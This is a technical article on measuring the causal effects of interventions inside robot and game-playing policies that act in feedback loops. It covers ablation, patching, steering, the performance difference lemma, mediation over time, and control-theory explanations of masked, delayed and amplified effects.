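# Causal interpretability of policies that act in feedback loops

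## Policies, feedback loops and interventions inside a network

Causal interpretability explains what a neural network does by changing values inside it and recording the result. Most of its methods come from work on language models, where an experiment typically uses one fixed input and reads one output. Researchers now apply the same methods to control policies, the networks that play video games or move robot arms. A control policy works in a feedback loop because its action changes the game or the robot's surroundings, and its next input comes from the changed scene. A change inside the network therefore affects later inputs as well as the current action. The loop may delay, amplify or cancel the visible result, so an experimenter who ignores the loop can easily misjudge what a component does.

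### A robot arm and a bowl

In one simulated task, a robot arm at a table with a plate and two identical black bowls is instructed to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate. The task comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of manipulation tasks.

The *state* is the complete condition of the scene at one instant, including the positions of the arm and every object. The *observation* is the sensor data, which consists of camera images and readings from the joints and gripper. Two different states can produce the same observation, for instance when the gripper hides the bowl from the camera. The *policy* is the neural network that turns the observation and the instruction into an *action*, here a command that moves the arm a little and opens or closes the gripper. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action, the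 sensors produce a new observation, and the cycle repeats. A *rollout* is one run of this repeated cycle from a starting state.

Some policies also have *memory*, meaning values the network keeps from one step to the next, or a record of past observations. Liu and colleagues gave their policies the history of observations because a single observation often leaves out something that matters. But *MEM* (2026), which adds memory to a robot policy, notes that most earlier models of its type act on one observation at a time.

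The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a rollout. LIBERO replaces the reward with a yes-or-no test of the goal, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the simulation once the test is passed. Researchers report the *success rate*, the share of rollouts that pass. This measure is coarse and can miss changes in how a policy behaves. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compared a robot policy with a version that had lost most of its internal connections between perception and action, over 100 real-world trials each. The original succeeded 64 times and the reduced version 67 times, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the typical duration of a successful trial fell from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds. Faster computation does not account for this gap, and the reduced policy moved the arm differently.

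### Changing values inside the network

Each time the policy turns an observation into an action, it computes many intermediate values, called *activations*. An *ablation* removes one component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average or a value from another case. *Activation patching* overwrites activations in one run with those stored from an earlier run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the bowl task, an experimenter might record activations while the instruction asks for the left-hand bowl and copy them into a run whose instruction asks for the right-hand one. If the arm now reaches left, those activations are enough to redirect the choice. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also use "activation patching" to refer to ablation and steering.

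*Steering* adds to activations or rescales them to push behaviour in a chosen direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) selected neurons whose contribution favoured words related to "low" and raised their activations while a real robot arm carried a toy penguin to a basket. The arm took a lower path than without the change.

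Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to edit. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active *features* out of many. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the gripper closing. They can then ablate or strengthen a feature instead of a neuron. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) set one feature at a time to zero during rollouts of robot policies and recorded how far the success rate fell.

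Researchers call these methods causal because they intervene. If an activation rises whenever the gripper closes, the activation may drive the closing, or both may follow from the same camera image. Overwriting the activation while keeping the input the same distinguishes these cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event causally depends on another if the first would happen if the second did, and would not happen if the second did not. Mueller also warns that when two components are each enough to produce a behaviour, the test misses both, because removing either one alone does not change the behaviour.

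### From one output to a whole rollout

In a standard patching test on a language model, the experimenter records an activation on the phrase "The managers", copies it into a run on "The manager" and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" toward "are". The same kind of test can be run on an image classifier. The patch may change the label but not the photograph, and the experiment ends with that one output.

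A policy acts in a *closed loop* when its actions alter its later observations. In the bowl task, the edit changes a command, the command moves the gripper, and the next camera image differs from the one the policy would otherwise have received. Any activations that depend on the image may then differ too, even in components the experimenter never touched. If the edit continues, it acts inside a network that is now processing inputs from a different course of events.

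Experimenters can also remove the feedback loop with an *open-loop test*, in which they run the policy on recorded observations and its outputs don't affect what comes next. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) used both open-loop and closed-loop tests on a walking robot's policy. In the open-loop test, the experimenters replaced parts of the input or memory in six different ways at 252 recorded moments and measured how much the action changed. This measures how strongly the action depends on memory at moments from normal walking. In the closed-loop test, they ran 21 further episodes and set the memory to zero before every call of the policy, which shows how the robot walks without any memory.

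When Häon and colleagues tested "slow" and "fast" steering on the real arm, they computed the steered commands at every step but executed only the unsteered ones. The commands became smaller under "slow" steering, but the test could not show what the arm would have done after executing the steered commands for several seconds.

*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017), like other theoretical work on reinforcement learning, represents the interaction of agent and environment as a graph that extends over time, with arrows from causes to effects. Interpretability work needs to add the policy's activations to each time step. Arrows then run from the state to the observation, from the observation to the activations, and from the activations to the action. The action and the current state both have arrows to the next state, where the pattern repeats. If the policy has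 memory, another arrow runs directly from the activations at one step to those at the next.

Editing an activation cuts the causal arrows that lead into it and sets its value by hand. Everything downstream may change. An edit at one time step can affect later steps through the world, for example by leaving a robot arm in a different position, or through memory, by changing what the network stores. If the policy has no memory, the edit can affect later steps only through the world. The physics stays the same. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a different policy changes how often each next state occurs, but not the rule for what follows from a given state and action.

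Many robot policies produce a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, from each observation. While the robot carries out a chunk without using a new image, the policy cannot react to the results of an edit.

### Delayed, amplified and masked effects

The effect of an ablation can be *delayed*. Suppose an ablation at the moment of grasping makes the gripper take the bowl too close to one side. The arm still lifts the bowl and carries it across the table much as usual, but when it lowers the bowl, the far edge catches on the plate and the bowl tips. A measurement of the arm's path in the second after the ablation would show almost no effect. The network needs no memory for this to happen, because the crooked grip is part of the state and persists until the bowl reaches the plate. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026)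 shows a related case in simulation. Steering of constant strength made an arm carry a mug higher than before, and the problem appeared when the arm reached the microwave it was supposed to put the mug in and hit the top.

Now suppose the edit moves the gripper a few millimetres during the approach. One finger strikes the rim and knocks the bowl towards the edge of the table. The policy has never handled a bowl in that position, so its next command is poor and the arm pushes the bowl further away. The effect is *amplified*, because a tiny change in one command has made the whole task fail. Both the environment and the policy contribute here, but the environment can amplify an effect alone, as when a wrong move makes the goal unreachable.

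Finally, suppose the edit pushes the arm two centimetres to the left while it carries the bowl through empty space. The next image shows the arm off course, the policy steers it back, and the bowl lands on the plate. The edit's effect is *masked* because the policy's own correction removes it from the outcome. Mueller retells a similar example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would have survived without any boulder, so survival does not depend on it. Likewise, the edit caused the correction that let the task succeed, but the success rate is the same with or without the edit. An experimenter who checked only whether the bowl reached the plate would conclude that the component does nothing, while a record of the arm's path would show the effect.

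These labels describe an edit in a particular situation. The two-centimetre push that the policy corrects in open space could knock over the bowl if it came during the grasp. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems, helps predict which of these outcomes will occur.

### Agents that play games

Much of the evidence comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts in an environment and training makes actions that lead to a higher return more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The coin is the only reward. The game builds each level from a numerical seed, so an experimenter can run the same level with and without an edit.

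In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that looks for a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters. Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

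Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Bush, Chung and colleagues used an eight-by-eight board with four boxes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and an edit to the agent's network that changes a single move may decide the whole game. Studies usually examine an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has memory and passes its information through the same layers several times before each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses a version with 1.29 million parameters, which is small enough to study in detail. Because DRC has memory, an edit can influence later moves even where the board looks the same as before.

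### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. The models that recur in intervention studies include OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, π0.5, with about 3 billion, and SmolVLA, with 450 million. π0.5 and SmolVLA each have a separate part, the *action expert*, that generates movements.

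LIBERO is the most common benchmark for such experiments, with 130 tasks in four suites. In all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, but the correct bowl starts in a different place each time. LIBERO-Object varies the object, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot should do in a fixed scene. LIBERO-100 combines these variations and includes ten longer tasks known as LIBERO-Long. Human operators gave 50 demonstrations of each task by controlling the robot remotely.

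A policy trained by imitation is in a feedback loop just as an agent trained by trial and error is, because the loop comes from how the policy runs. An imitating arm that misplaces its gripper next receives an image of the misplaced gripper. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) identified the problem this creates. A learner's outputs determine its later inputs, so a single mistake can lead it to observations that the expert never produced, where it makes more mistakes. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached with the actions it should have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained used plain imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations, which has no such step.

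There is also a practical reason, since much of the 2026 work on interventions in policies uses VLA models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) alone reports more than 420,000 rollouts on five VLA models and one policy without language input. In it, fine-tuned VLA models succeed in over 90% of LIBERO trials, but the paper also cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, never succeeded after the objects were moved slightly. Policies this sensitive to position probably mask fewer disturbances and amplify more of them than their success rates suggest. When an ablation makes one of them fail, the ablated component may have been essential to the task, or the edit may only have moved the arm to a place from which the policy never learned to recover.

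## Choosing which causal effect to measure

An experimenter can measure what an ablation does to a single action, what that one change does to the outcome, or what ablating throughout a rollout does. The results often differ widely. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to measure its *estimand*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability studies should state their estimands, because a word like "mechanism" can stand for different quantities in different papers. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines ten papers that make causal claims about network internals. None had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support those claims. Lin and Liu picked the ten deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field, but a second audit of 30 papers with two human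 coders had similar results.

### Three effects of one ablation

Let π be the original policy and π′ the same network with the ablation in place. At step t of a rollout the policy is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives reward rₜ. The expression π(a | s) is the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s, and J(π) is its average return. If the only reward is 1 for a completed task, J(π) is the success rate.

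The *fixed-state effect* is the change in the action when the observation and the memory stay the same:

F(s, a) = π′(a | s) − π(a | s)

For a policy that always gives the same command in the same state, one can subtract one command from the other. This effect shows whether the component influences the action in that state, and an open-loop test is enough to measure it.

The *pulse effect* is the change in the later outcome when the experimenter ablates at one step only and then restores the network. Its formula needs two quantities from reinforcement learning, both of which describe the future under the original policy. The *value* Vₜ(s) is the average return from step t onward, starting in state s. The *action value* Qₜ(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a. Writing Σₐ for a sum over all actions, the pulse effect is

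δₜ(s) = Σₐ π′(a | s) Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) = Σₐ F(s, a) Qₜ(s, a)

The two forms agree because Vₜ(s) is the average of Qₜ(s, a) over the original policy's choices. In the second form, the pulse effect is the fixed-state effect with each action weighted by its consequences. Shifting between two equally good actions therefore has no pulse effect, however large the shift, but even a slight shift towards a disastrous action can have a large one. The pulse effect measures whether what the component does at this moment affects the outcome.

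The *sustained effect* is the change in the outcome when the experimenter ablates at every step:

Δ = J(π′) − J(π)

One option is to measure how well the policy does the task without the component. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* does this by holding one feature at zero through whole rollouts. Among the features its method ranked highest in OpenVLA, the top three accounted for nearly all of the fall in success rate.

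A policy under sustained ablation still responds to its observations. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish a *hard* intervention, which sets a variable to a constant, from a *soft* one, which changes how a variable depends on its causes but keeps some of the dependence. Setting an activation to zero is a hard intervention on the activation but usually a soft one on the action. The ablated policy can therefore correct some of its errors, and the sustained effect includes those corrections.

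The fixed-state and sustained effects can rank components differently. *Prism* (2026) studies a board-game policy that assigns each position to a concept and chooses its move on that basis. To measure the fixed-state effect, *Prism* replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases, which shows that the concepts influence moves. To measure the sustained effect, it ablated one concept at a time over 500 games, playing a random legal move wherever that concept came up. Without ablation the policy won every game. Ablating its most used concept, which came up in 33.0% of positions, lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while ablating another that came up in 15.4% lowered it by 48.2 points. How often a policy uses a component is thus a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. The size of each drop depends both on what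 the concept contributed and on how much a random move harms the policy's chances in those positions.

Pulse effects resemble the effects measured in micro-randomised trials in medicine, where a phone app decides at random, many times over weeks or months, whether to send the user a prompt. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) defines the effect of one prompt on the final outcome by comparing two courses of events that follow the trial's usual rule except at one decision point, where only one includes the prompt. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) instead compares courses with no further treatment for a set period after the decision. It also points out that the effect depends on the rule that produced the history before the decision. Likewise, the pulse effect of an ablation is well defined only once the experimenter has specified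 which policy brought the robot to this state and which policy takes over afterwards.

### The performance difference lemma

The *performance difference lemma* shows how to add up pulse effects to get the sustained effect. Measuring the pulse effect at every step of some normal rollouts and adding the results generally gives the wrong answer. Kakade and Langford (2002) stated the lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits them but adds that the lemma was implicit in earlier work. Robot and game experiments usually stop after a fixed number of steps. The version for that case is simpler, and Sun (2021) sets it as an exercise in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*.

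Take one rollout of the ablated policy. At each step, add the original policy's value in the next state and subtract its value in the current state:

Σₜ [rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)] = Σₜ rₜ − V₁(s₁)

Here Σₜ is a sum over all steps. The values telescope, meaning that each value in the middle of the rollout appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the last step is zero because no reward can follow, so only the value of the starting state remains.

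Now average both sides over many rollouts of the ablated policy, starting from the same states as the original policy's rollouts. On the right, the average of Σₜ rₜ is J(π′) and the average of V₁(s₁) is J(π), which leaves the sustained effect. On the left, the average of rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) for a given state and action is Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) by definition. Because the ablated policy chose the action, averaging over its choices turns each bracket into a pulse effect. With E′ for an average over rollouts of the ablated policy, the result is

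J(π′) − J(π) = Σₜ E′[δₜ(sₜ)]

The sustained effect equals the sum of pulse effects measured in the states that the *ablated* policy visits. This holds even if the ablation is large or the policy is poor. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a slightly more general form for fixed-length episodes that can start from any stage.

The terms of the lemma's sum can also be measured by ablating for the first k steps of a rollout and then restoring the network for the rest. With k = 0 this is the original policy, and with k equal to the number of steps it is the fully ablated one. Raising k by one adds one pulse in the states that the ablated policy has reached by then, so the resulting change in average return is one term of the sum. Plotting average return against k shows when during the task the ablation does damage.

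Adding up pulse effects over the original policy's states gives a different number. Kakade and Langford describe this kind of "measure mismatch". They consider a policy that follows the new rule with a small probability α at each step and the old rule otherwise. The change in return is α times the sum over the old policy's states, plus an error of order α². The sum is therefore a good prediction for an ablation that the experimenter applies rarely, but it can be badly wrong for one that is always on. The size of the mistake depends on how errors propagate through the loop, which the theorems on compounding error address.

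The original policy's states can still give an exact answer if the *ablated* policy finishes every rollout. Swapping π and π′ in the derivation gives this sum over the original policy's states. Taking both the states and the continuation from the original policy introduces error, and this happens when someone takes normal rollouts and ablates one step at a time.

### A 20-step example

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the original policy never makes an error, and an ablation causes an error with probability 0.05 at each step. The fixed-state effect is a 5-percentage-point increase in the probability of a wrong action in every state. The sustained effect depends on what happens after an error.

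First, suppose each error adds one step, during which the policy recovers safely. The expected number of extra steps is 20 × 0.05, or one. An error has no other effect, so the ablated policy makes its 20 decisions in the same states as the original. The pulse effects therefore sum to one step whether the experimenter measures them in the original policy's states or the ablated policy's.

If any error is fatal, the policy succeeds only if it gets through all 20 steps without one, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The success rate therefore falls by 64 percentage points. An experimenter who measures pulse effects in normal rollouts will find that ablating any single step lowers the success rate by 5 points, and adding up 20 of these effects gives a predicted drop of 100 points. For a 40-step task, the predicted drop would be 200 points, which is impossible.

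The naive sum overstates the loss because a rollout can fail only once. By the time the ablated policy reaches step 10, it has already failed in 37% of rollouts, and another error in those rollouts has no effect. The average pulse effect at step 10 over the ablated policy's states is therefore 5 × 0.95⁹, or 3.2 points. At step 20 it is 1.9 points. The 20 terms add up to 64 points, consistent with the lemma. If the experimenter switches the ablation on at random in only a tenth of the steps, the error probability is 0.005 per step. The naive sum is then 10 points, close to the true loss of 9.5.

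The naive sum can also be too small. Suppose the task can tolerate one error but fails after a second. Ablating the component at any single step of a normal rollout then causes no failures, because the restored network makes no second error, so the naive sum is zero. But under sustained ablation, the probability of two or more errors, and therefore of failure, is 26%. An experimenter who tested only one step at a time would wrongly conclude that the component is irrelevant to the task.

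In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) found both the weakness of local measurements and this kind of dependence in a real robot policy, although they intervened on its inputs instead of its activations. They divided 30 LIBERO tasks into phases and replaced a camera image, the joint readings or the instruction during chosen phases, then let OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, finish the task in closed loop. The most important input changed from one phase to another in 25 of the 30 tasks. The outcomes of these rollouts identified the inputs critical for success more faithfully than the immediate change in the action did. Some pairs of inputs from different phases could partly substitute for each other, like the two chances in the last version of the 20-step task. In those pairs, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one was missing as when it was present.

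### Memory as part of the state

The telescoping argument works only if the state contains everything that the future depends on, apart from new randomness. With a recurrent policy, the future depends on the policy's memory as well as the scene. The Sokoban agent DRC, for example, can face the same board twice with different memories and move differently from then on, so a board does not have a single value. The lemma holds again if the state consists of both the scene and the memory. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) derives a version of the lemma for agents that act on an internal memory. When the values in this version depend on the memory alone, the formula has an extra term, equal to the accumulated gap between those values and values that also depend on the environment's state. For robot policies that output chunks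 of commands, the state must also include the commands still waiting in the queue, because they affect what happens next.

At each step, a recurrent policy outputs both an action and a new memory, and a one-step ablation can alter either. Suppose the gripper is about to hide the bowl from the camera, and the ablation stops the network from storing the bowl's location. The current action may stay the same, so that the fixed-state effect on it is zero, but a few steps later the arm reaches for the wrong place. A fixed-state test on a recurrent policy should compare the new memory as well as the action, and a pulse experiment must let the altered memory persist after the ablation ends.

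### Mediation over time

The sustained effect may arise through several routes, and *mediation analysis* separates the part that comes through each. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, extend this method to repeated decisions. Their data come from a study in which 1,565 medical interns either did or did not receive a phone notification each day for six months. The outcome is the day's mood score. The mediators, through which the notification may affect mood, are the day's step count and hours of sleep. The state is the previous day's mood.

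Ge and colleagues first separate immediate from delayed effects. For an ablation, their method compares the average reward at step t in three kinds of rollout: the ablated policy throughout, the ablated policy until just before t with the original policy acting at t, and the original policy throughout. The difference between the first two is the *immediate* effect of the action at t. The difference between the last two is the *delayed* effect of earlier actions, which reaches step t through the state. They then split each effect into a *direct* part and a part that goes through the mediator. The table gives the estimates for sending notifications with probability 0.75 compared with sending none. Its last column describes a hypothetical bowl task in which the reward falls with the energy used and with the bowl's distance from the plate, and the mediator is contact between finger and bowl.

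| Effect | Route | Change in mood | Counterpart in the bowl task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate direct | current action → reward | −0.007 | The current command uses more energy |
| Immediate mediated | current action → mediator → reward | 0.000 | The current command knocks the bowl away |
| Delayed direct | earlier action → state → reward | −0.085 | An earlier command left the arm off course |
| Delayed mediated | earlier action → mediator → state → reward | −0.008 | An earlier command knocked the bowl, which is still out of place |

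The total effect is −0.100, with a standard error of 0.041, and 93% of it is delayed, so a study that measured only same-day effects would have missed most of it. The imbalance is more extreme in robot benchmarks, because when a task gives its only reward at the end, actions before the last step have no immediate effect on reward. Ge and colleagues assign each change in reward to the step at which the reward arrives, while the performance difference lemma assigns it to the step at which the policy acted differently. Summing either set of terms over the rollout gives the sustained effect.

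The mediator can also be an event during the rollout. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, treat the choice between two policies as the cause and the return as the outcome. In their example, an agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and opening the door could be the mediator. To get the effect through such an event, they multiply how much better the baseline policy does when the event occurs than when it does not by how much the choice of policy changes the event's probability. Suppose an ablation lowers the share of rollouts with a secure grip from 95% to 55%, and the original policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts with a secure grip and in none without. The effect through the grip is then 0.9 × 0.4, a loss of 36 percentage points in the success rate. This calculation assumes that nothing else makes both a secure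 grip and success more likely. If an easy arrangement of objects does, the product overstates the importance of the grip.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask about a single rollout that has already happened: how would it have ended if one action had been different and chance events had fallen the same way? They divide the answer into a part carried by later actions and a part carried by state transitions. Let a be the actual action and b the alternative. Write Y(b, a) for the outcome if b is the action taken but all later actions are those that would have followed a, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

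Y(b, b) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a, b) − Y(a, a)] + [Y(b, b) − Y(a, b)]

The first bracket changes only the later actions. The second changes the action itself and lets its physical consequences follow, with the new later actions already in place. In a simulated sepsis case where treatment failed, a different drug decision at step 10 would have led to success with probability 82%. Of this effect, 45.6% came through the later decisions of the clinician and an AI assistant, and 54.4% through the patient's state.

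The order of the brackets matters, as the masked two-centimetre push to the left shows. The push has zero total effect on success because the policy corrects it. Suppose a two-centimetre miss is enough to fail. The bowl then misses on the left with the push alone and on the right with the correction alone. The first bracket is therefore −1, because the correcting commands make an unpushed rollout fail, and the second is +1, because adding the push makes the rollout succeed again. Measuring each part against the untouched rollout would give −1 twice, for a total of −2, which is impossible when the outcome is either success or failure.

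All these quantities are *path-specific effects*, which travel only along chosen arrows in the causal graph. For a recurrent policy, the most useful paths to separate are the one through the world and the one through memory. An experimenter can separate them by running the ablated and unablated networks on the same input at the step of interest. Executing the ablated network's action while storing the unablated network's memory isolates the path through the world, and swapping which network supplies the action and which supplies the memory isolates the path through memory. The two effects need not add up to the full pulse effect, for the same reason that the brackets above depend on their order.

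### What a simulator can measure and what logs can estimate

A simulator that can save and reload its state makes most of these effects directly measurable. The experimenter can continue from one saved state with and without a one-step ablation, turn the ablation off after k steps, or replay one rollout's commands after a change in another. Giving the network the same memory and the simulator the same random numbers also removes the need for some strong assumptions. For example, Triantafyllou and colleagues have to assume a particular form of noise to infer from a record how random events would have turned out, but a simulator can repeat those events. Effects through physical mediators are harder to measure. To separate a command's direct effect from its effect through contact, the experimenter must combine one policy's command with the contact that the other policy would have produced. Some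 of these combinations are physically impossible, such as a collision with a bowl that the finger is nowhere near.

Logged data need more care when the intervention was not random. Suppose a monitor on a warehouse robot switches on steering whenever the arm drifts off course. Drift makes both steering and failure more likely, so rollouts with steering may fail more often even if steering helps. Comparing only moments with equal drift solves this for a single decision. Over many decisions, that comparison is biased because the current drift is partly a result of earlier steering, and holding it equal removes some of that steering's effect from the estimate. Statisticians call this *time-varying confounding*. The epidemiologist James Robins developed the standard adjustments. One is to model how each state depends on the past and simulate the intervention forward. Another is to reweight the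 records so that the intervention no longer depends on the drift.

Ge and colleagues name the assumptions that such estimates need:

- *Consistency*: the recorded outcome is the one that the recorded actions would produce if someone set them deliberately.
- *Sequential randomisation*: given the recorded past, nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the outcome.
- *Positivity*: every action of interest had some chance of occurring in the situations where it matters.

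In a simulated test, methods that treat each decision as separate gave correct results when earlier actions did not affect the state and biased results when they did.

Logs from a policy that acts alone can easily meet the second assumption, provided they include its observations and memory, because the policy has no other information to act on. But a human operator who occasionally takes over may react to things the logs don't record. Positivity is harder to meet with logs from an unablated robot policy. If the policy always gives the same command in the same state, its logs contain no examples of the different commands the ablated policy would have given.

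An experimenter can avoid the problem by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to ablate. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains, for phone prompts, that this design guarantees sequential randomisation, so the effect of one step can be estimated from averages over the data. One set of rollouts then gives the pulse effect at every step, measured while the other steps are randomly ablated. The sustained effect is much harder to estimate this way, because with a fair coin and 20 steps, only about one rollout in a million has the ablation on throughout. Running the policy with the ablation always on takes far fewer rollouts.

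### Matching claims to effects

Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports, for instance by treating a concept that can be predicted from activations as one that controls the output. Even a change to the output may not change the outcome in a feedback loop. A claim that a unit is used should therefore include a time and a state, and a claim that it is needed should include a task and a set of starting states.

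| Claim | Quantity to measure | Experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This unit encodes X" | How well its activation predicts X | Fit a predictor to recorded activations | Whether the policy uses X |
| "This unit is used now" | Fixed-state effect | Ablate on one recorded input and memory; compare the action and new memory | Whether the change matters for the outcome |
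| "Its work at this step matters" | Pulse effect | Ablate for one step, restore, finish the rollout | What repeated ablation would do |
| "This unit is needed for the task" | Sustained effect | Ablate at every step from the task's usual starting states | Whether the unit does task-specific work or the edit only leads to unfamiliar states |
| "The damage happens while grasping" | Pulse effects in the ablated policy's states | Stop the ablation after k steps, for each k | Which route the damage takes |
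| "The effect runs through memory" | Path-specific effect | Execute the original action but store the ablated memory | How the memory and world routes interact |
| "This edit caused this failure" | Counterfactual effect in one rollout | Repeat the rollout without the edit and with the same random events | Whether the edit causes failures elsewhere |

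## Predicting when feedback hides, delays or amplifies an effect

Two ablations can have the same effect at a fixed state, yet one may leave the outcome unchanged while the other makes the policy fail the task. Control theory explains much of this difference by how strongly the loop opposes a deviation and how fast a small deviation shrinks or grows. An experimenter can estimate both from a few extra rollouts. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an ablation within a single forward pass, without feedback from the environment.

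### Loop gain and sensitivity

Feedback is *negative* when a deviation leads to an action that opposes it. Suppose a steady force would push a robot arm 10 cm off course if the policy did not respond. Suppose also that each centimetre of deviation makes the policy issue commands worth 9 cm of correction. This ratio of correction to deviation is the *loop gain*, L. The arm comes to rest where the deviation y equals the push minus the correction:

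y = 10 − 9y, so y = 10/(1 + 9) = 1 cm

The loop has shrunk the disturbance's effect by the factor 1/(1 + L), which engineers call the *sensitivity* (S). Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* derives it as the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback.

Feedback also protects the outcome against damage to the policy. If an ablation halves the loop gain to 4.5, the arm ends up 1.8 cm off course instead of 1 cm. A task that tolerates a 2 cm error still succeeds, even though the policy has lost half of its response. Losing the other half as well would leave the arm the full 10 cm off course. Ablating one component at a time misses this redundancy, as Mueller warns.

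No policy can suppress every disturbance this well. Loop gain depends on how quickly the disturbance changes, because a correction takes time to act and may arrive when the disturbance has already reversed. The engineer Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that suppression at some frequencies has to be paid for with amplification at others. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, since pushing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, gives the formula for a stable loop with one input and one output whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

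(1/π) ∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = Σₖ pₖ

Here ω is the frequency, and the pₖ are the unstable poles of the system without feedback, which are growth rates when they are real numbers. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero, and frequencies with S below 1 must be balanced by others with S above 1. If there are any, the sum is positive, and the frequencies with S above 1 must more than offset those with S below 1. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to the difference in speed between the system with and without feedback.

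An intervention's effect depends on its timing as well as its strength. The same loop can compensate for a constant steering offset but amplify one that switches rapidly.

### Three small loops

The simplest useful model describes the state with one number, x, the arm's distance from its intended path. The command is u, and x′ is the distance at the next step.

**A constant offset.** In the environment x′ = x + u, the policy u = −0.5x halves any deviation at each step. If we add a steering offset of 0.2 to every command, x goes from zero to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 and settles at 0.4. There the policy's own command is −0.2, which cancels the offset, so the total command is zero, just as in an unedited rollout. The remaining effect is in the arm's position, so someone who looked only at the actions late in the rollout would miss it.

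An *integral controller* would remove that shift too. It keeps a running total of past deviations and continues correcting until the deviation is gone. Let m be this memory, with m′ = m + 0.1x and u = −0.5x − m + 0.2. The deviation then peaks at 0.33 after three steps, falls below 0.05 by step 10 and decays to zero after a slight overshoot. The memory settles at 0.2, the size of the offset. Late in the rollout, the steered and unsteered runs have the same state and total action and differ only in memory. A recurrent policy could learn to behave like this.

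The waterbed effect appears in the version without memory if the offset changes sign at every step. Each correction arrives one step late, after the offset has changed sign, so it adds to the offset instead of opposing it, and the total command swings by 0.27 instead of 0.2. In this loop, feedback shrinks offsets that take more than about nine steps to complete a cycle and enlarges faster ones.

Suppose instead that an ablation halves the gain from 0.5 to 0.25 in the same environment. After five steps, 24% of an initial deviation remains, compared with 3% for the intact policy. After 20 steps, almost nothing remains in either case. The ablation slows recovery considerably, but a measurement at the end of the rollout would miss this.

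In the unstable environment x′ = 1.2x + u, a deviation grows by 20% per step unless the policy acts. The policy u = −kx with gain k = 0.5 gives x′ = 0.7x, so deviations shrink toward zero. Cutting the gain to 0.1 gives x′ = 1.1x, and an error of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. Yet with the state held fixed at x = 0.01, the cut changes the command by only 0.004. The growth is also easy to miss early on, because the error is still below 0.03 after ten steps.

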